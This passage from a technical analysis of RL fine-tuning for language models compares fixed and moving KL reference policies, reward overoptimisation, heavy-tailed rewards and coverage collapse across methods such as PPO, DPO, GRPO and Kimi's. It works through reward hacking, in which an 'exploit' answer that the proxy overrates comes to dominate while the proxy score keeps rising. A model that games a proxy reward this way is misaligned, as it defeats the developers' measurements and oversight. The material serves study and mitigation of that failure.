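| 7 | 1.2 million | 55 per cent |
| 10 | 485 million | 99.8 per cent |

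The last column assumes the worst case, in which the outcome gets the highest reward and every other answer gets the lowest. If the other answers score halfway up the range, five rounds make the outcome at most 148 times as likely, rather than 22,000.

If the base probability is p, the guarantee is useful for roughly β · log(1/p)/R rounds, or about seven here. Making the outcome a thousand times rarer would add only three or four rounds.

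### An exploit that takes over late

The next example has an answer that the proxy overrates, with β = 1.

| Answer | Base probability | Proxy reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.8999 | 1 | 1 |
| Good | 0.1000 | 2 | 2 |
| Exploit | 0.0001 | 3 | −5 |

The proxy is exactly right about the first two answers. A thousand samples from the base policy would include the exploit less than one time in ten, so a developer could easily miss it. Exact rounds with a moving prior give:

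| Rounds | Ordinary | Good | Exploit | Average proxy | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.100 | 0.0001 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 0.768 | 0.232 | 0.0006 | 1.23 | 1.23 |
| 3 | 0.305 | 0.681 | 0.014 | 1.71 | 1.60 |
| 5 | 0.050 | 0.827 | 0.123 | 2.07 | 1.09 |
| 7 | 0.004 | 0.475 | 0.521 | 2.52 | −1.65 |
| 10 | 0.00002 | 0.043 | 0.957 | 2.96 | −4.70 |

For the first three rounds, training moves most of the probability from the ordinary answer to the good one, as the developer hoped. By the fifth round that gain is gone, and by the tenth the model nearly always gives the exploit. The average proxy reward rises throughout, so a developer who tracked only that number would not notice the problem.

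*GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, attributes this kind of failure to pairs of outputs that the proxy ranks in the wrong order. If the reference policy gives both outputs the same probability, a single reweighting makes the worse one more likely than the better one. In the example, the base policy delays this because it initially makes the exploit a thousand times rarer than the good answer. The exploit's relative odds grow by a factor of 2.7 per round, so it takes about seven rounds to catch up. The delay doesn't depend on how harmful the exploit is, so the probabilities in the table would be the same if its true value were −500.

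The average reward, as shown earlier, rises at a rate equal to its own variance. The same calculation for the true value, with λ = k/β as before, gives

rate of change of the average true value with λ = covariance of the true value and the proxy under the current policy

The covariance has to be measured under the current model because it changes during training. Under the base policy, the correlation between proxy and true value is 0.97, so a check against careful human ratings would make the proxy look excellent. The correlation falls to 0.21 after three rounds and −0.79 after five. The true value peaks between the third and fourth rounds, where the covariance passes through zero. Wei and Zhang's condition for users' rewards to keep rising despite an attacker also depends on a covariance under the current model, so it has to hold in every round.

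### When a KL limit protects

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the proxy as the true value V plus an error X. They ask when a KL penalty is enough to make training on the proxy worthwhile. (Goodhart's law says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.)

The answer is reassuring if the error is independent of the true value and extreme errors are rare enough. The weight then splits into two parts:

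exp((V + X)/β) = exp(V/β) · exp(X/β)

The second part is independent of V, so the average true value rises exactly as it would with a perfect reward. The error only increases the KL divergence from the base policy needed for a given gain. If V and X are both normally distributed with variance 1, and β = 1, each round raises the average proxy by 2 and the average true value by 1. After k rounds, the KL divergence is k², twice what a perfect reward would need for the same gain. More rounds never lower the average true value in this case.

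Independence is a strong condition, and it is not enough for the proxy to be right on average at every level of true value. Kwa and colleagues describe a proxy that meets this weaker condition but is noisy only for mediocre answers. Suppose the true value V has a standard normal distribution, errors with a variance of 4 affect answers with V between −1 and 1, and the proxy is exact for all others. Reweighting soon favours mediocre answers whose errors raise their scores, and the average true value never exceeds 1, no matter how many rounds are run. With an independent error, it would grow without limit.

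A KL penalty helps most when the reward is easy to exploit. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports runs on school mathematics problems in which a small language model graded the answers of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Before training, the model solved 37.5 per cent of the test problems. Training without a KL penalty reduced this to 1.9 per cent, while training with one raised it to 55.5 per cent. When a rule checked the answers instead, the penalty made almost no difference (72.4 per cent with it and 72.9 without). For a smaller model trained with the same rule, the penalty lowered accuracy from 52.1 to 44.2 per cent.

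*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) also finds that policies trained on an ordinary proxy do much better with a KL penalty than without one. It argues that a reward model trained to underrate unfamiliar answers makes the penalty unnecessary. This seems the more direct remedy, because distance from the base policy is only a rough guide to where a proxy is wrong. In the experiments of *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), the true reward under a KL penalty kept rising only while the policy stayed close to its starting point. A method that tracked which answers the reward model could score reliably let the policy move much further without harm.

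### Heavy-tailed errors

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a level t falls more slowly than any exponential in t. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy is heavy-tailed under the base policy, some policies have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy. If the true value is light-tailed, such a policy achieves hardly more true value than the base policy.

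The construction puts probability of about c/t on answers with a reward above t and leaves the rest of the distribution almost unchanged. This adds at least about c to the average reward. The KL divergence from the original distribution is roughly c/t times the log of the factor by which those answers became more likely. With a heavy tail, that log grows more slowly than t, so the divergence approaches zero as t grows.

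For example, suppose the base policy exceeds a reward of t with probability 1/t³. Moving 1 per cent of the probability to rewards above 1,000 adds about 15 to the average reward and gives a KL divergence of 0.15 from the base policy. Moving 0.001 per cent to rewards above a million adds the same amount, with a divergence of only 0.0003. If that probability is instead e⁻ᵗ, adding 10 to the average in this way gives a divergence of about 10, however large t is.

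Exponential reweighting fails when the reward has a heavy tail, because the average of exp(r/β) is infinite at every temperature and neither rule has a target. In the borderline case of an exponential tail, a moving prior can have a target for several rounds and then lose it. If the chance of the reward exceeding t is e⁻ᵗ and β = 4, the average reward is 1 under the base policy and 1.33, 2 and 4 after the first three rounds. The fourth round has no target, although it applies the same weights as the first three.

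Rewards for texts of limited length are always bounded, so a real run can't reach these infinities, which only describe a tendency. Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and mostly found scores close to a normal distribution. They also searched for token strings with unusually high scores. A policy that used the best of these 1 per cent of the time would gain only about 0.02 in average reward for a KL divergence of 13.35. They don't conclude that KL penalties are safe, since future rewards may have heavier tails. Capping the reward would prevent the catastrophe but can introduce another error. For instance, a trading program with capped rewards would have no reason to avoid huge losses.

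Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, made a proxy reward heavy-tailed by raising its scores to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping their sign. This leaves the ranking of answers unchanged but makes rare high scores enormous. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on this proxy and measured the outcome with a stronger reward model. Researchers call the stronger model's score the gold reward because it stands in for what people want. Under a KL penalty, the gold reward rose and then collapsed while the proxy reward kept rising.

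With a penalty based on Rényi divergence, the gold reward rose and levelled off. Rényi divergences are a family of measures, each with an order α, that includes KL divergence as the limit when α approaches 1:

D_α(π ‖ π₀) = log( Σ π(y)^α · π₀(y)^(1−α) ) / (α − 1)

Higher orders penalize large probability ratios more heavily, even on rare answers. As the order goes to infinity, the measure becomes the log of the largest ratio π(y)/π₀(y), which is the ratio that exp(R/β) bounds. Bounds on this ratio also combine simply over several rounds, unlike bounds on KL divergence.

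Zhang and colleagues saw the same contrast in a second test, where the policy attacked a reward model with nonsensical strings of tokens. Part of the benefit may come from a stronger penalty, because they kept β at 1 throughout and a Rényi divergence of order above 1 is at least as large as the KL divergence for the same policy.

### Overoptimisation curves, old and new

The pattern of a rising proxy reward and a falling gold reward goes back to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). The paper used a fixed gold reward model in place of human raters and trained proxy reward models on its labels. As the policy moved away from the base policy, the gold reward first rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, then stalled or fell. A KL penalty raised the proxy reward at a given distance from the base policy but did not measurably improve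 the gold reward there. The exploit example is consistent with this, since the fixed target is the best policy for the proxy at its distance but may still be poor for the true value.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, add the amount of training data to the picture. If a proxy has learned from M comparisons between answers and the policy may move a KL divergence of K, they find that the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

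√(min(log M, K))

The log M arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the labels contain no information about the others. Even a perfect choice among 2M normally distributed rewards gains only about √(2 · log 2M) standard deviations.

They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy they recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n selection reached. With the smallest proxy and error-free labels, √(log M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation and √M only 80.3 per cent. Plain log M explained 99.0 per cent, so the exact form of the growth is less certain than the fact that it is very slow. The results were nearly the same when they reweighted 8,192 sampled answers per prompt by the exponential of the proxy, which gives the fixed target restricted to those samples.

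The formula suggests a KL budget of about log M. In the earlier example with normally distributed rewards, k exact rounds reach a KL divergence of k²/2, so this budget allows roughly 3.6 rounds with 600 comparisons and 5.0 with 300,000. On this estimate, five hundred times as much data allows one or two more rounds.

The theory of Aouad and colleagues explains why gains stop but not why the gold reward falls afterwards. Their proof uses a proxy equal to the best estimate of the true reward given the comparisons. The policy's average true reward then equals its average proxy reward, so optimising the proxy further can't lower the average true reward. The gold reward can fall only if the proxy systematically overrates some answers, as in the exploit example.

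### A low fixed temperature carries the same risk

In the ideal case, a moving prior is no worse than a fixed prior at the same effective temperature. A single reweighting of the base policy at β = 0.1 gives the policy in the last row of the exploit table, which has an average true value of −4.70. A developer who keeps the base policy as the reference but sets β too low therefore takes the same risk. The risk comes from a low effective temperature, and with a moving prior the effective temperature falls every round.

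The two rules differ most in practice when training runs too long. With a fixed target at β = 1, the average true value settles at 1.23. With a moving prior, it passes 1.60 but later collapses unless someone stops training, and the proxy doesn't show when to stop. The fixed target at β = 1 avoids this collapse but misses most of the available gain. Three rounds with the moving prior, or one round at β = 1/3, would be better than either using the fixed target at β = 1 or letting the moving prior run on.

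Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, reach a similar conclusion for a softened form of best-of-n, which picks among the samples with exponential weights. Always picking the top-scoring sample is preferable if the proxy is perfect, but an intermediate temperature gives the best balance when the proxy has errors. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove a broader result about agents that pursue a fixed, imperfect reward for outcomes. Under their conditions, highly capable agents cause catastrophe, random behaviour is harmless, and limiting capability by the right amount gives valuable results.

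A partial anchor helps only if it stops the policy at the right point. In the exploit example, giving the base policy half of the KL penalty holds training at the two-round policy, which has a true value of 1.43, but giving it a tenth leads to the ten-round policy. Mixing in a tenth of original data is hardly better, since it keeps the ordinary answer at a probability of 0.10 but the exploit still ends up with 0.88.

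### Refreshing the reward model between rounds

A developer can also collect new ratings of the current policy's answers after each round and retrain the reward model on them. By then the exploit is more common, so raters are more likely to see it. A later reward can cancel an earlier error because a moving prior adds up the rewards from all rounds.

Suppose training uses the old proxy for five rounds and a corrected one, equal to the true value, for the sixth. The exploit's total is 5 · 3 − 5 = 10 and the good answer's is 12. The exploit's share falls from 12 per cent to 0.01 per cent, and the average true value rises from 1.09 to 1.98. Even after ten rounds with the old proxy, one corrected round raises the average from −4.70 to 1.86.

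The recovery is this fast only because the correction is so large. If the new reward model scores the exploit at 1, just below the good answer's 2, each new round undoes one bad round. After ten bad rounds, it would take eight rounds with the new model to bring the exploit below 1 per cent. A developer who restarts from the base policy with the new reward model does not have to undo the bad rounds.

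The sum also has an advantage. It is k times the average of k reward models, so errors that differ between models partly cancel, but errors that all the models share add up in full.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested such loops over four rounds. A 7-billion-parameter model stood in for the human raters, and the policy had 410 million parameters. When each round restarted from the base policy and the reward model trained on all the ratings so far, the gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed from round to round. The improvement began to level off after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained. When the reward models were small, averaging the scores of successive models was no better than using the latest one, which suggests that the models shared many errors. Combining reward models helped more when they were larger.

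Continuing from the last policy was the least reliable choice. Those runs overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered. Their average gold reward was no higher than zero in the third and fourth rounds. Runs that pooled ratings the same way but restarted from the base policy kept improving. The KL penalty was very small (β = 0.0001), so the starting point probably mattered more than the reference policy.

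Exact reweighting would have let the continued runs recover, as in the exploit example. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to a loss of variety in the policy's answers during the long training. A corrected reward can make a good answer common again only if the policy still produces it often enough to appear in the samples.

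## Limited samples and incomplete training

An exact round raises the probability of every top-scoring answer the policy can give, however rare. In practice, a round has only a batch of samples and a limited number of gradient steps, so the batch may lack a rare answer and training may stop before it reaches its target. Both errors matter more with a moving prior, because the next round starts from the resulting policy.

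### Answers missing from the batch

If an answer has probability 0.001, 64 samples will all miss it 94 per cent of the time (0.999⁶⁴). *F-GRPO* (2026) analyses finite sampling in the same setting, where N independent answers to a fixed prompt are each correct with probability μ, so a batch contains no correct answer with probability (1 − μ)ᴺ. The rare answer's share of a 64-sample batch is right on average, but in any single batch it is either zero or at least 1/64, which is about 16 times its true share.

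If every batch comes from the base policy, each has the same chance of containing the answer, and ten batches of 64 all miss it 53 per cent of the time. A loop that samples from its own latest policy may miss the answer more often, because training on other answers can lower its probability. If that probability falls by a fifth after each miss, the chance that all ten batches miss the answer rises to 75 per cent.

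If a model fitted each batch exactly, any answer missing from a batch would get zero probability, and reweighting could never raise it again. In the running example, 53 per cent of first batches of 64 contain neither C nor D, the two best answers, so those runs would lose both in round one. Neural networks fit less exactly and leave some probability on answers missing from the batch. A rare proof may even become more likely if it resembles a sampled one. How much this helps depends on the network and the task, and can't be predicted from the reweighting formula.

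Sampling from the latest policy also produces many more good answers once some have appeared. If the rounds in the running example were exact, the first four batches would contain about 59 copies of C or D on average, compared with between two and three in four batches from the base policy.

Sampling error also changes the ratio between tied answers. Rad and colleagues compare this to genetic drift, the random change in how common a gene is in a small population. Quadrupling the number of samples only halves the fluctuations. Suppose only C and D are left, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and each round fits the model exactly to 64 samples. D's share then moves by about 0.05 in a typical round, and later rounds have no tendency to reverse the change. By the standard approximation from population genetics, one of the two answers disappears after about 64 rounds on average, and D is the survivor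 one time in five. With a fixed prior and fresh samples from the base policy, the errors in different batches are independent, so pooling the batches brings the estimated ratio closer to 4 to 1.

### How fitting errors add up

Let eₖ(y) be the error that round k leaves in the log-probability of answer y. Apart from a constant shared by all answers, a real round gives

log πₖ₊₁(y) = log πₖ(y) + r(y)/β + eₖ(y)

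After k rounds, the policy is proportional to

π₀(y) · exp(k · r(y)/β + e₀(y) + e₁(y) + … + eₖ₋₁(y))

A fitting error of e has the same effect as a reward error of β · e. Over k rounds, random errors partly cancel, so their sum grows roughly with the square root of k, while consistent errors and the reward term both grow with k. For example, if training adds 0.1 to the log-probability of short answers in every round, 30 rounds make them 20 times as likely relative to long ones. With the base policy as a fixed reference, the same error in the final fit would make them only 1.1 times as likely.

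Stopping each round early can be harmless if it shrinks every change in log-odds by the same proportion. With a moving prior, ten rounds that each make half the full change then have the same effect as five exact rounds. With a fixed reference, later training makes up the shortfall. If each round closes half the remaining log-odds distance to the target, ten rounds close 99.9 per cent of the original distance.

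Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, propose a way to measure how much of the intended change a real update makes. After each update, they recompute the log-probabilities of the sampled answers. For each prompt, they compare the change in log-probability for one of the best-scoring answers with the change for one of the worst. In an exact round, the difference between these two changes equals the difference between the two answers' (possibly rescaled) rewards, divided by the temperature. The measure covers only sampled answers, so it can't detect the loss of an answer outside the sample.

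Another experiment in the same paper suggests that real training can stop far from its target. Jia and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with three combinations of reward scale and KL penalty. The gap in reward between correct and incorrect answers, divided by β, was 5,000, 2,000 or 200. Even the smallest of these multiplies the target odds of a correct answer by about 10⁸⁷, so the three targets are practically identical on the training problems. Yet runs with larger values levelled off earlier and reached higher final accuracy. The targets can't explain these differences, but the path of training might, since the reward scale also changes the size of the gradient steps.

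Average reward is a poor guide to whether rare answers are surviving. Suppose a round reaches its target except that it drops an answer with target probability 0.001. The KL divergence of the new policy from the target is then only about 0.001, because the divergence averages over the answers that the new policy gives. Huang and colleagues prove that a round can't reduce the average reward by more than β times this divergence. For the probability of a top-scoring answer, their guarantee is much weaker:

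√(probability after k rounds) ≥ √(base probability) − sum of √(KL error) over the rounds

If the base probability is 0.01 and every round has a KL error of 0.0001, this guaranteed minimum falls to zero after ten rounds. With errors of 0.000001, it is still 0.0081. The bound is pessimistic because it leaves out the increases from reweighting.

### Why policy gradients favour common answers

Plain policy-gradient methods don't reweight the policy even with unlimited samples. They adjust the model's parameters in the direction that raises the average reward fastest. If each answer has its own parameter, that parameter changes at a rate of

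probability of the answer × (its reward − the average reward)

The gradient has a factor of the current probability that exact reweighting lacks. In the running example, the gradient at the base policy raises B's parameter 5 times as fast as C's and 21 times as fast as D's, although C and D earn twice B's reward. The odds of C against B therefore fall at first, while an exact round at β = 1 multiplies them by 2.7.

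Rad and colleagues derive this difference for an idealised version of GRPO with very small steps. In their simplest case, every answer is either good or bad, and p is the probability of a good one. Exact reweighting raises the log-odds of a good answer at a constant rate, whereas the gradient raises them at a rate proportional to p · (1 − p). The gradient's rate is 250 times lower at p = 0.001 than at p = 0.5. Dividing rewards by their standard deviation, as GRPO does, makes the rate proportional to the square root of p · (1 − p), which reduces this gap but doesn't remove it.

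The table shows the training time needed to raise p to one half, assuming good answers earn one more unit of reward than bad ones and the checker makes no errors.

| Starting probability | Exact reweighting | Plain gradient | Gradient with rescaled rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.2 | 13 | 5.3 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 108 | 20 |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 1,013 | 63 |

The columns use different units of time because a developer can choose the learning rate, so times are best compared within a column. Lowering the starting probability from 0.1 to 0.001 makes exact reweighting take about 3 times as long, the plain gradient 76 times and the rescaled gradient 12 times.

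Gradient training also slows near the end. Under exact reweighting, the probability of a bad answer eventually shrinks exponentially. Rad and colleagues find that under gradient training with rescaled rewards and an error-free checker, it falls only as the inverse square of training time.

### Coverage collapse with a fixed reference

Because of this preference for common answers, training can make the best answer much rarer before making it common. Huang and colleagues call this effect coverage collapse and prove it for REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, with or without a KL penalty towards the base policy. Their proof uses one prompt and the following answers, where ε is the largest acceptable gap between the policy's average reward and the best reward.

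| Answer | Reward | Base probability |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 1/6 |
| Near-best | 1 − 3ε | 1/3 |
| About 1/ε others, together | 0 | 1/2 |

The base policy's coverage number is 6, and 26 samples from it include the best answer with 99 per cent probability, so best-of-n selection would easily solve this problem. Sampling error and interference between answers cannot have caused the collapse, because the gradients are exact and every answer has its own parameter.

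Each worthless answer is so rare that its own parameter hardly moves, so training reduces their total share mainly by raising the parameters of the two good answers. The near-best answer starts out twice as likely as the best one, so its parameter rises about twice as fast. This widens its lead, which gives it a larger share of the next update. The average reward rises at every step of this phase because a good answer is replacing worthless ones, but the best answer becomes rare. Once the near-best answer dominates, the gradient favouring the best one is tiny because it is proportional to both the small difference in reward and the best answer's small probability.

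Huang and colleagues show that for any ε up to 1/64 and any learning rate α up to 1/5, a run that ends up permanently within ε of the best reward must first pass through a policy whose coverage number is at least

(1/7) · exp(1/(4√ε))

It also needs at least exp(1/(4√ε))/(630 · α · √ε) gradient steps. Without a KL penalty, the minimum number of steps grows faster, in proportion to exp(1/(16ε)).

At ε = 0.01, the lower bound on coverage is 1.7, which is uninformative because the base policy's coverage is already 6. At ε = 0.001, the bound is 388. At ε = 0.0001, the probability of the best answer must at some point fall below one in 10 billion, and training takes at least 57 billion steps even at the highest learning rate the theorem covers.

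The KL penalty doesn't prevent this. To end up within ε of the best reward, a run needs a β of at most about 2.2ε, and such a weak penalty pulls the policy back strongly only after the best answer has become extremely rare. The fixed target at this β still gives the best answer at least twice the probability of the near-best one. An answer can therefore have plenty of probability under both the base policy and the fixed target, but almost none under the policies on the path between them.

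This is compatible with the earlier result that any step raising the penalised objective brings the policy closer to the fixed target. That result measures distance by KL(π ‖ π*), which averages over the current policy's answers, so the policy can be close to the target while hardly ever giving the best answer. For example, if the target splits its probability 2 to 1 between the best and near-best answers, a policy that gives only the near-best one has a divergence of just log 3, or about 1.1.

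The theorem describes a worst case, in which a policy stuck on the near-best answer earns only 3ε less than the best reward, or 0.0003 less in the most extreme case above. Many developers would accept that loss.

Huang and colleagues therefore also ran a version with a larger gap, in which the near-best answer has a reward of 0.8 and the best answer has a base probability of 1/16. This version falls outside the theorem's exact conditions. They compared a fixed reference at β = 0.042 with reference resets at β = 1.28, using exact gradients and the same learning rate for both.

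| Reference | Gradient steps to reach an average reward of 0.99 |
|---|---|
| Fixed | 7,364 |
| Reset every 100 steps | 2,911 |
| Reset every 10 steps | 520 |

By the β/k rule, exact rounds with a moving prior at β = 1.28 would reach 0.99 in round 30. The run with resets every 100 steps reached it 11 steps into its thirtieth round, so its rounds must have been almost exact. The run with resets every 10 steps needed 52 rounds, so its rounds were far from complete, but it used less than a fifth as many gradient steps. The fixed target at β = 0.042 is almost the same policy that 30 exact rounds produce. In this example, fixed and moving priors were therefore equivalent in the policy they led to, but not in the number of gradient steps needed to reach it.

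Huang and colleagues tried five reset intervals, and an interval of 10 steps was the fastest. The result shows that resets can help a great deal on this kind of problem, but not how common such problems are in language-model training.

### What reference resets guarantee

Their general scheme, Approximate Policy Mirror Descent (APMD), uses the moving prior with inexact rounds. It resets the reference whenever training gets close enough to the current round's target.

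Let C be the base policy's coverage number and T the number of rounds. Huang and colleagues prove that the final policy's gap to the best reward is at most

β · log(2C) / T

provided that in every round, the KL divergence of the new policy from that round's exact target is at most

1 / (64 · C · T² · log(eT))

Here e is the base of the natural logarithm. The guarantee is the same as for exact rounds except for the factor of 2 inside the logarithm. At β = 1 and C = 100, guaranteeing a gap of 0.1 takes 53 rounds, compared with 47 for exact rounds.

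The accuracy condition is very strict, though, and in this example it requires each round's KL error to be below about 0.00000001. The limit depends on the coverage number C because forgetting a rare answer increases KL divergence very little, and on T² because errors add up over the rounds. A more detailed version of the bound gives early errors more weight than late ones. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and incomplete rounds can work well, as in the fast run with resets every 10 steps.

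The same condition limits the loss of coverage on most prompts. With 53 rounds, the theorem guarantees that on at least 78 per cent of prompts, every policy produced during training gives top-scoring answers at least half as often as the base policy does. On the remaining prompts, that rate could fall by more than half.

To turn this into a bound on total training cost, Huang and colleagues assume softmax linear policies. In such a model, a fixed list of d numerical features describes each prompt and answer, and training changes only the weights on these features:

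π(y|x) ∝ exp(weighted sum of the features of x and y)

They also assume that the reward is a weighted sum of the same features. This makes every round's target exactly representable, because a full round adds the reward's weights, divided by β, to the policy's weights.

For policy-gradient training with resets, if B is the product of the largest feature vector's length and the length of the reward's weight vector, then setting β = B gives these bounds, up to constants and logarithms:

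- **Gradient steps:** C · B³ / ε³
- **Samples:** C · B³ · (d + log(1/δ)) / ε³

Here δ is the chance of failure that the developer will accept. The cube comes from multiplying the number of rounds, which grows in proportion to 1/ε, by the number of steps per round, which grows in proportion to C/ε² because of the accuracy requirement. Halving the acceptable gap therefore multiplies the bound by eight. If we ignore constants and logarithms, the exponential bound for a fixed reference exceeds this one only when ε is below roughly 0.0001, so the asymptotic comparison is of little use at moderate accuracy.

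Resets help here because they allow a much higher β, and this stronger penalty keeps each round's target close to its starting policy. In the proof, the target never makes any answer more than e⁴ (about 55) times as likely as the current policy does, so the gradient can't become negligible while the policy is still far from the target. With a fixed reference, such a high β would leave the final policy too close to the base policy. Fresh samples don't replace resets, because the collapse occurs even with exact gradients, which are equivalent to unlimited fresh samples at every step.

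### Large networks and faulty rewards

Neither theorem establishes what happens in a large neural network. Training changes a network's internal features as well as the weights on them, so an update for one answer affects many others. These side effects could protect or suppress a rare good answer. Huang and colleagues expect coverage collapse to persist in more complicated settings, but they don't prove it. Their accuracy condition applies to any kind of policy, so resets would preserve coverage in a large network that met it. But they don't show that a large network can meet it, and the network may be unable to represent some rounds' targets. The theory also treats each answer as a single unit, while the probability ratios for long texts can be very large.

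The theorems define the best answers by the reward used in training, so they do not protect against a faulty reward. In the earlier exploit example, preserving coverage would keep the exploit available.

Plain policy gradients could accidentally delay the exploit's takeover. Under the base policy in that example, the exploit is so rare that the gradient raises the good answer's parameter about 470 times as fast as the exploit's. Exact reweighting, by contrast, favours the exploit over the good answer from the first round. If the reward is faulty, a method that recovers rare good answers more reliably will also recover rare exploits more reliably.

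## Which prior common training methods use

Papers on training methods usually give a loss function without saying whether the prior moves. The name of a method doesn't settle it either, since developers run GRPO both with a constant reference policy and with one that they reset. Three questions are enough to classify most methods:

1. Which policy generated the training samples?
2. Which policy appears in the KL penalty or log-ratio?
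3. Do the weights still separate the remaining answers after one exact round?

In a method with a KL penalty or a log-ratio, the prior is the reference policy in that term, and the samples only help to estimate the objective. If a method fine-tunes on weighted samples without such a term, the prior is the policy that generated them, unless the developer corrects the weights. A moving prior changes the target only if the weights still differ between answers, and with an exact pass/fail filter they stop differing after one round.

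### Methods with a fixed reference

In standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model on people's comparisons of answers. They then use an algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimization) to train the policy to maximize the reward model's score minus a penalty for distance from the base policy. The samples come from the latest policy, but the penalty is always measured from the base policy, so the target is fixed. PPO also clips the ratio between the new policy's probabilities and those of the policy that generated the batch, which limits each update but doesn't change the target.

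DPO (direct preference optimization) needs no separate reward model. It trains directly on pairs of answers in which one is preferred, and assumes that the chance of preferring y₁ to y₂ is a logistic function of r(y₁) − r(y₂). At the fixed target, every pair satisfies

β · [log(π(y₁)/π₀(y₁)) − log(π(y₂)/π₀(y₂))] = r(y₁) − r(y₂)

The normalising constant cancels because both answers belong to the same prompt. DPO therefore replaces the reward difference with the left-hand side and adjusts π until it predicts the preferences. If the pairs link all the answers the base policy can give, only the fixed target satisfies the equation for every pair, regardless of where the answers came from.

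Online DPO draws new pairs from the latest policy but keeps the base policy in the log-ratio. Huang and colleagues point out that it has the same solution as the penalised objective with a fixed reference. They also classify the newer SPO and A*-PO as fixed-reference methods because the policy in the denominator of the log-ratio never changes.

In the running example at β = 1, the base policy's odds of C against A are about 1 to 113. One exact round raises them to 1 to 15. A second round of online DPO leaves them there, because the log-odds are already 2 higher than under the base policy, which matches the reward difference. If the latest policy were in the denominator instead, the second round would raise the log-odds by another 2, bringing the odds to about 1 to 2, even with the same pairs and rewards.

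### GRPO with a constant reference

GRPO is more complicated because it rescales rewards by the latest policy's results. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, analyses it for answers that are either right or wrong. Each round samples answers from the previous policy and penalises divergence from a fixed reference policy. The analysis leaves out clipping and assumes that each round finds the best possible policy for its objective.

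Let p be the previous policy's success rate on a prompt. A right answer gets the rescaled reward (1 − p)/√(p(1 − p) + ε), and a wrong one gets −p/√(p(1 − p) + ε), where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The difference between them is 1/√(p(1 − p) + ε), so the next policy's odds of success are

reference policy's odds · exp(1/(β · √(p(1 − p) + ε)))

The previous policy affects this result only through p. Its odds don't appear, so its gains don't carry over to the next round as they would with a moving prior. The table compares this rule with one that uses the same rescaled rewards but updates the reference every round. The base success rate is 0.1, β is 1, and ε is 0.00001, the value in Mroueh's plots.

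| Round | Success rate, constant reference | Success rate, updated reference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.9999 |
| 4 | 0.45 | above 0.9999 |

With a constant reference, the success rate overshoots at first because rewards have a small spread at a success rate of 0.1, which enlarges the rescaled rewards. It then settles at a fixed point, a success rate that produces a target with the same success rate. Mroueh proves that the fixed point is above the reference policy's success rate and that, under mild conditions, the success rate converges to it. If each round is only approximately optimal, the success rate stays near the fixed point as long as the errors are small.

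Both columns use fresh samples from the latest policy in every round, so fresh samples alone don't create a moving prior.

A constant reference guarantees that the target stops moving, but at a low β it may stop only when wrong answers have almost disappeared. At β = 0.5, for example, the first round raises the success rate to 0.99. This reduces the spread and makes the next round's rescaled rewards much larger. The log-odds of success then level off at about 630, so a wrong answer would practically never appear.

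### Methods that update the reference

Xiong and colleagues' iterative DPO algorithm allows either a fixed or a moving reference. In each round, two versions of the policy generate answers. The developer adds the resulting pairs to all earlier ones, trains on the whole collection, and either keeps π₀ as the next reference or replaces it with the new policy. Xiong and colleagues treat this choice as a setting that controls the strength of regularisation. They expect a fixed reference to help outside the training tasks and a moving one to help on them.

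The old pairs don't restore the old prior, because they only help estimate reward differences. If the developer instead fine-tuned on good answers pooled from all rounds, the pool would act as a prior that mixes the earlier policies.

The preference labels can matter more than the reference. Developers often build preference pairs for mathematics from a right and a wrong answer, and always mark the right one as preferred. Whichever reference it uses, the DPO loss then keeps falling as the odds of the right answer rise, so no finite odds minimise it. β and the reference still affect how training proceeds, but when the developer stops training determines how far the odds move.

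REBEL, another method for learning from pairs, fits the difference between two log-ratios to the difference between the rewards. In the on-policy version that Huang and colleagues analyse, the latest policy generates both answers and serves as the reference, so each round has the moving-prior target. The original method allows the second answer to come from another source, such as the base policy, but this wouldn't restore the base prior because the latest policy would still be in the denominator of both log-ratios.

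Moonshot AI's Kimi models use a similar approach with single answers. In each round, *Kimi k1.5* (Kimi Team, Du and colleagues, 2025) takes the current model as the reference and trains towards the policy proportional to that reference times the exponential of the reward. The trained model becomes the reference for the next round. The team also resets the optimizer, which keeps running averages of past gradients, because each round is a new optimisation problem.

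The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) gives the loss for the next model. For each problem, the previous policy writes several answers, and training minimises the average of

(r(y) − average reward of the answers − β · log(π(y)/πₖ(y)))²

There is no separate KL penalty, but the log-ratio has the same role, and πₖ in its denominator makes the prior move.

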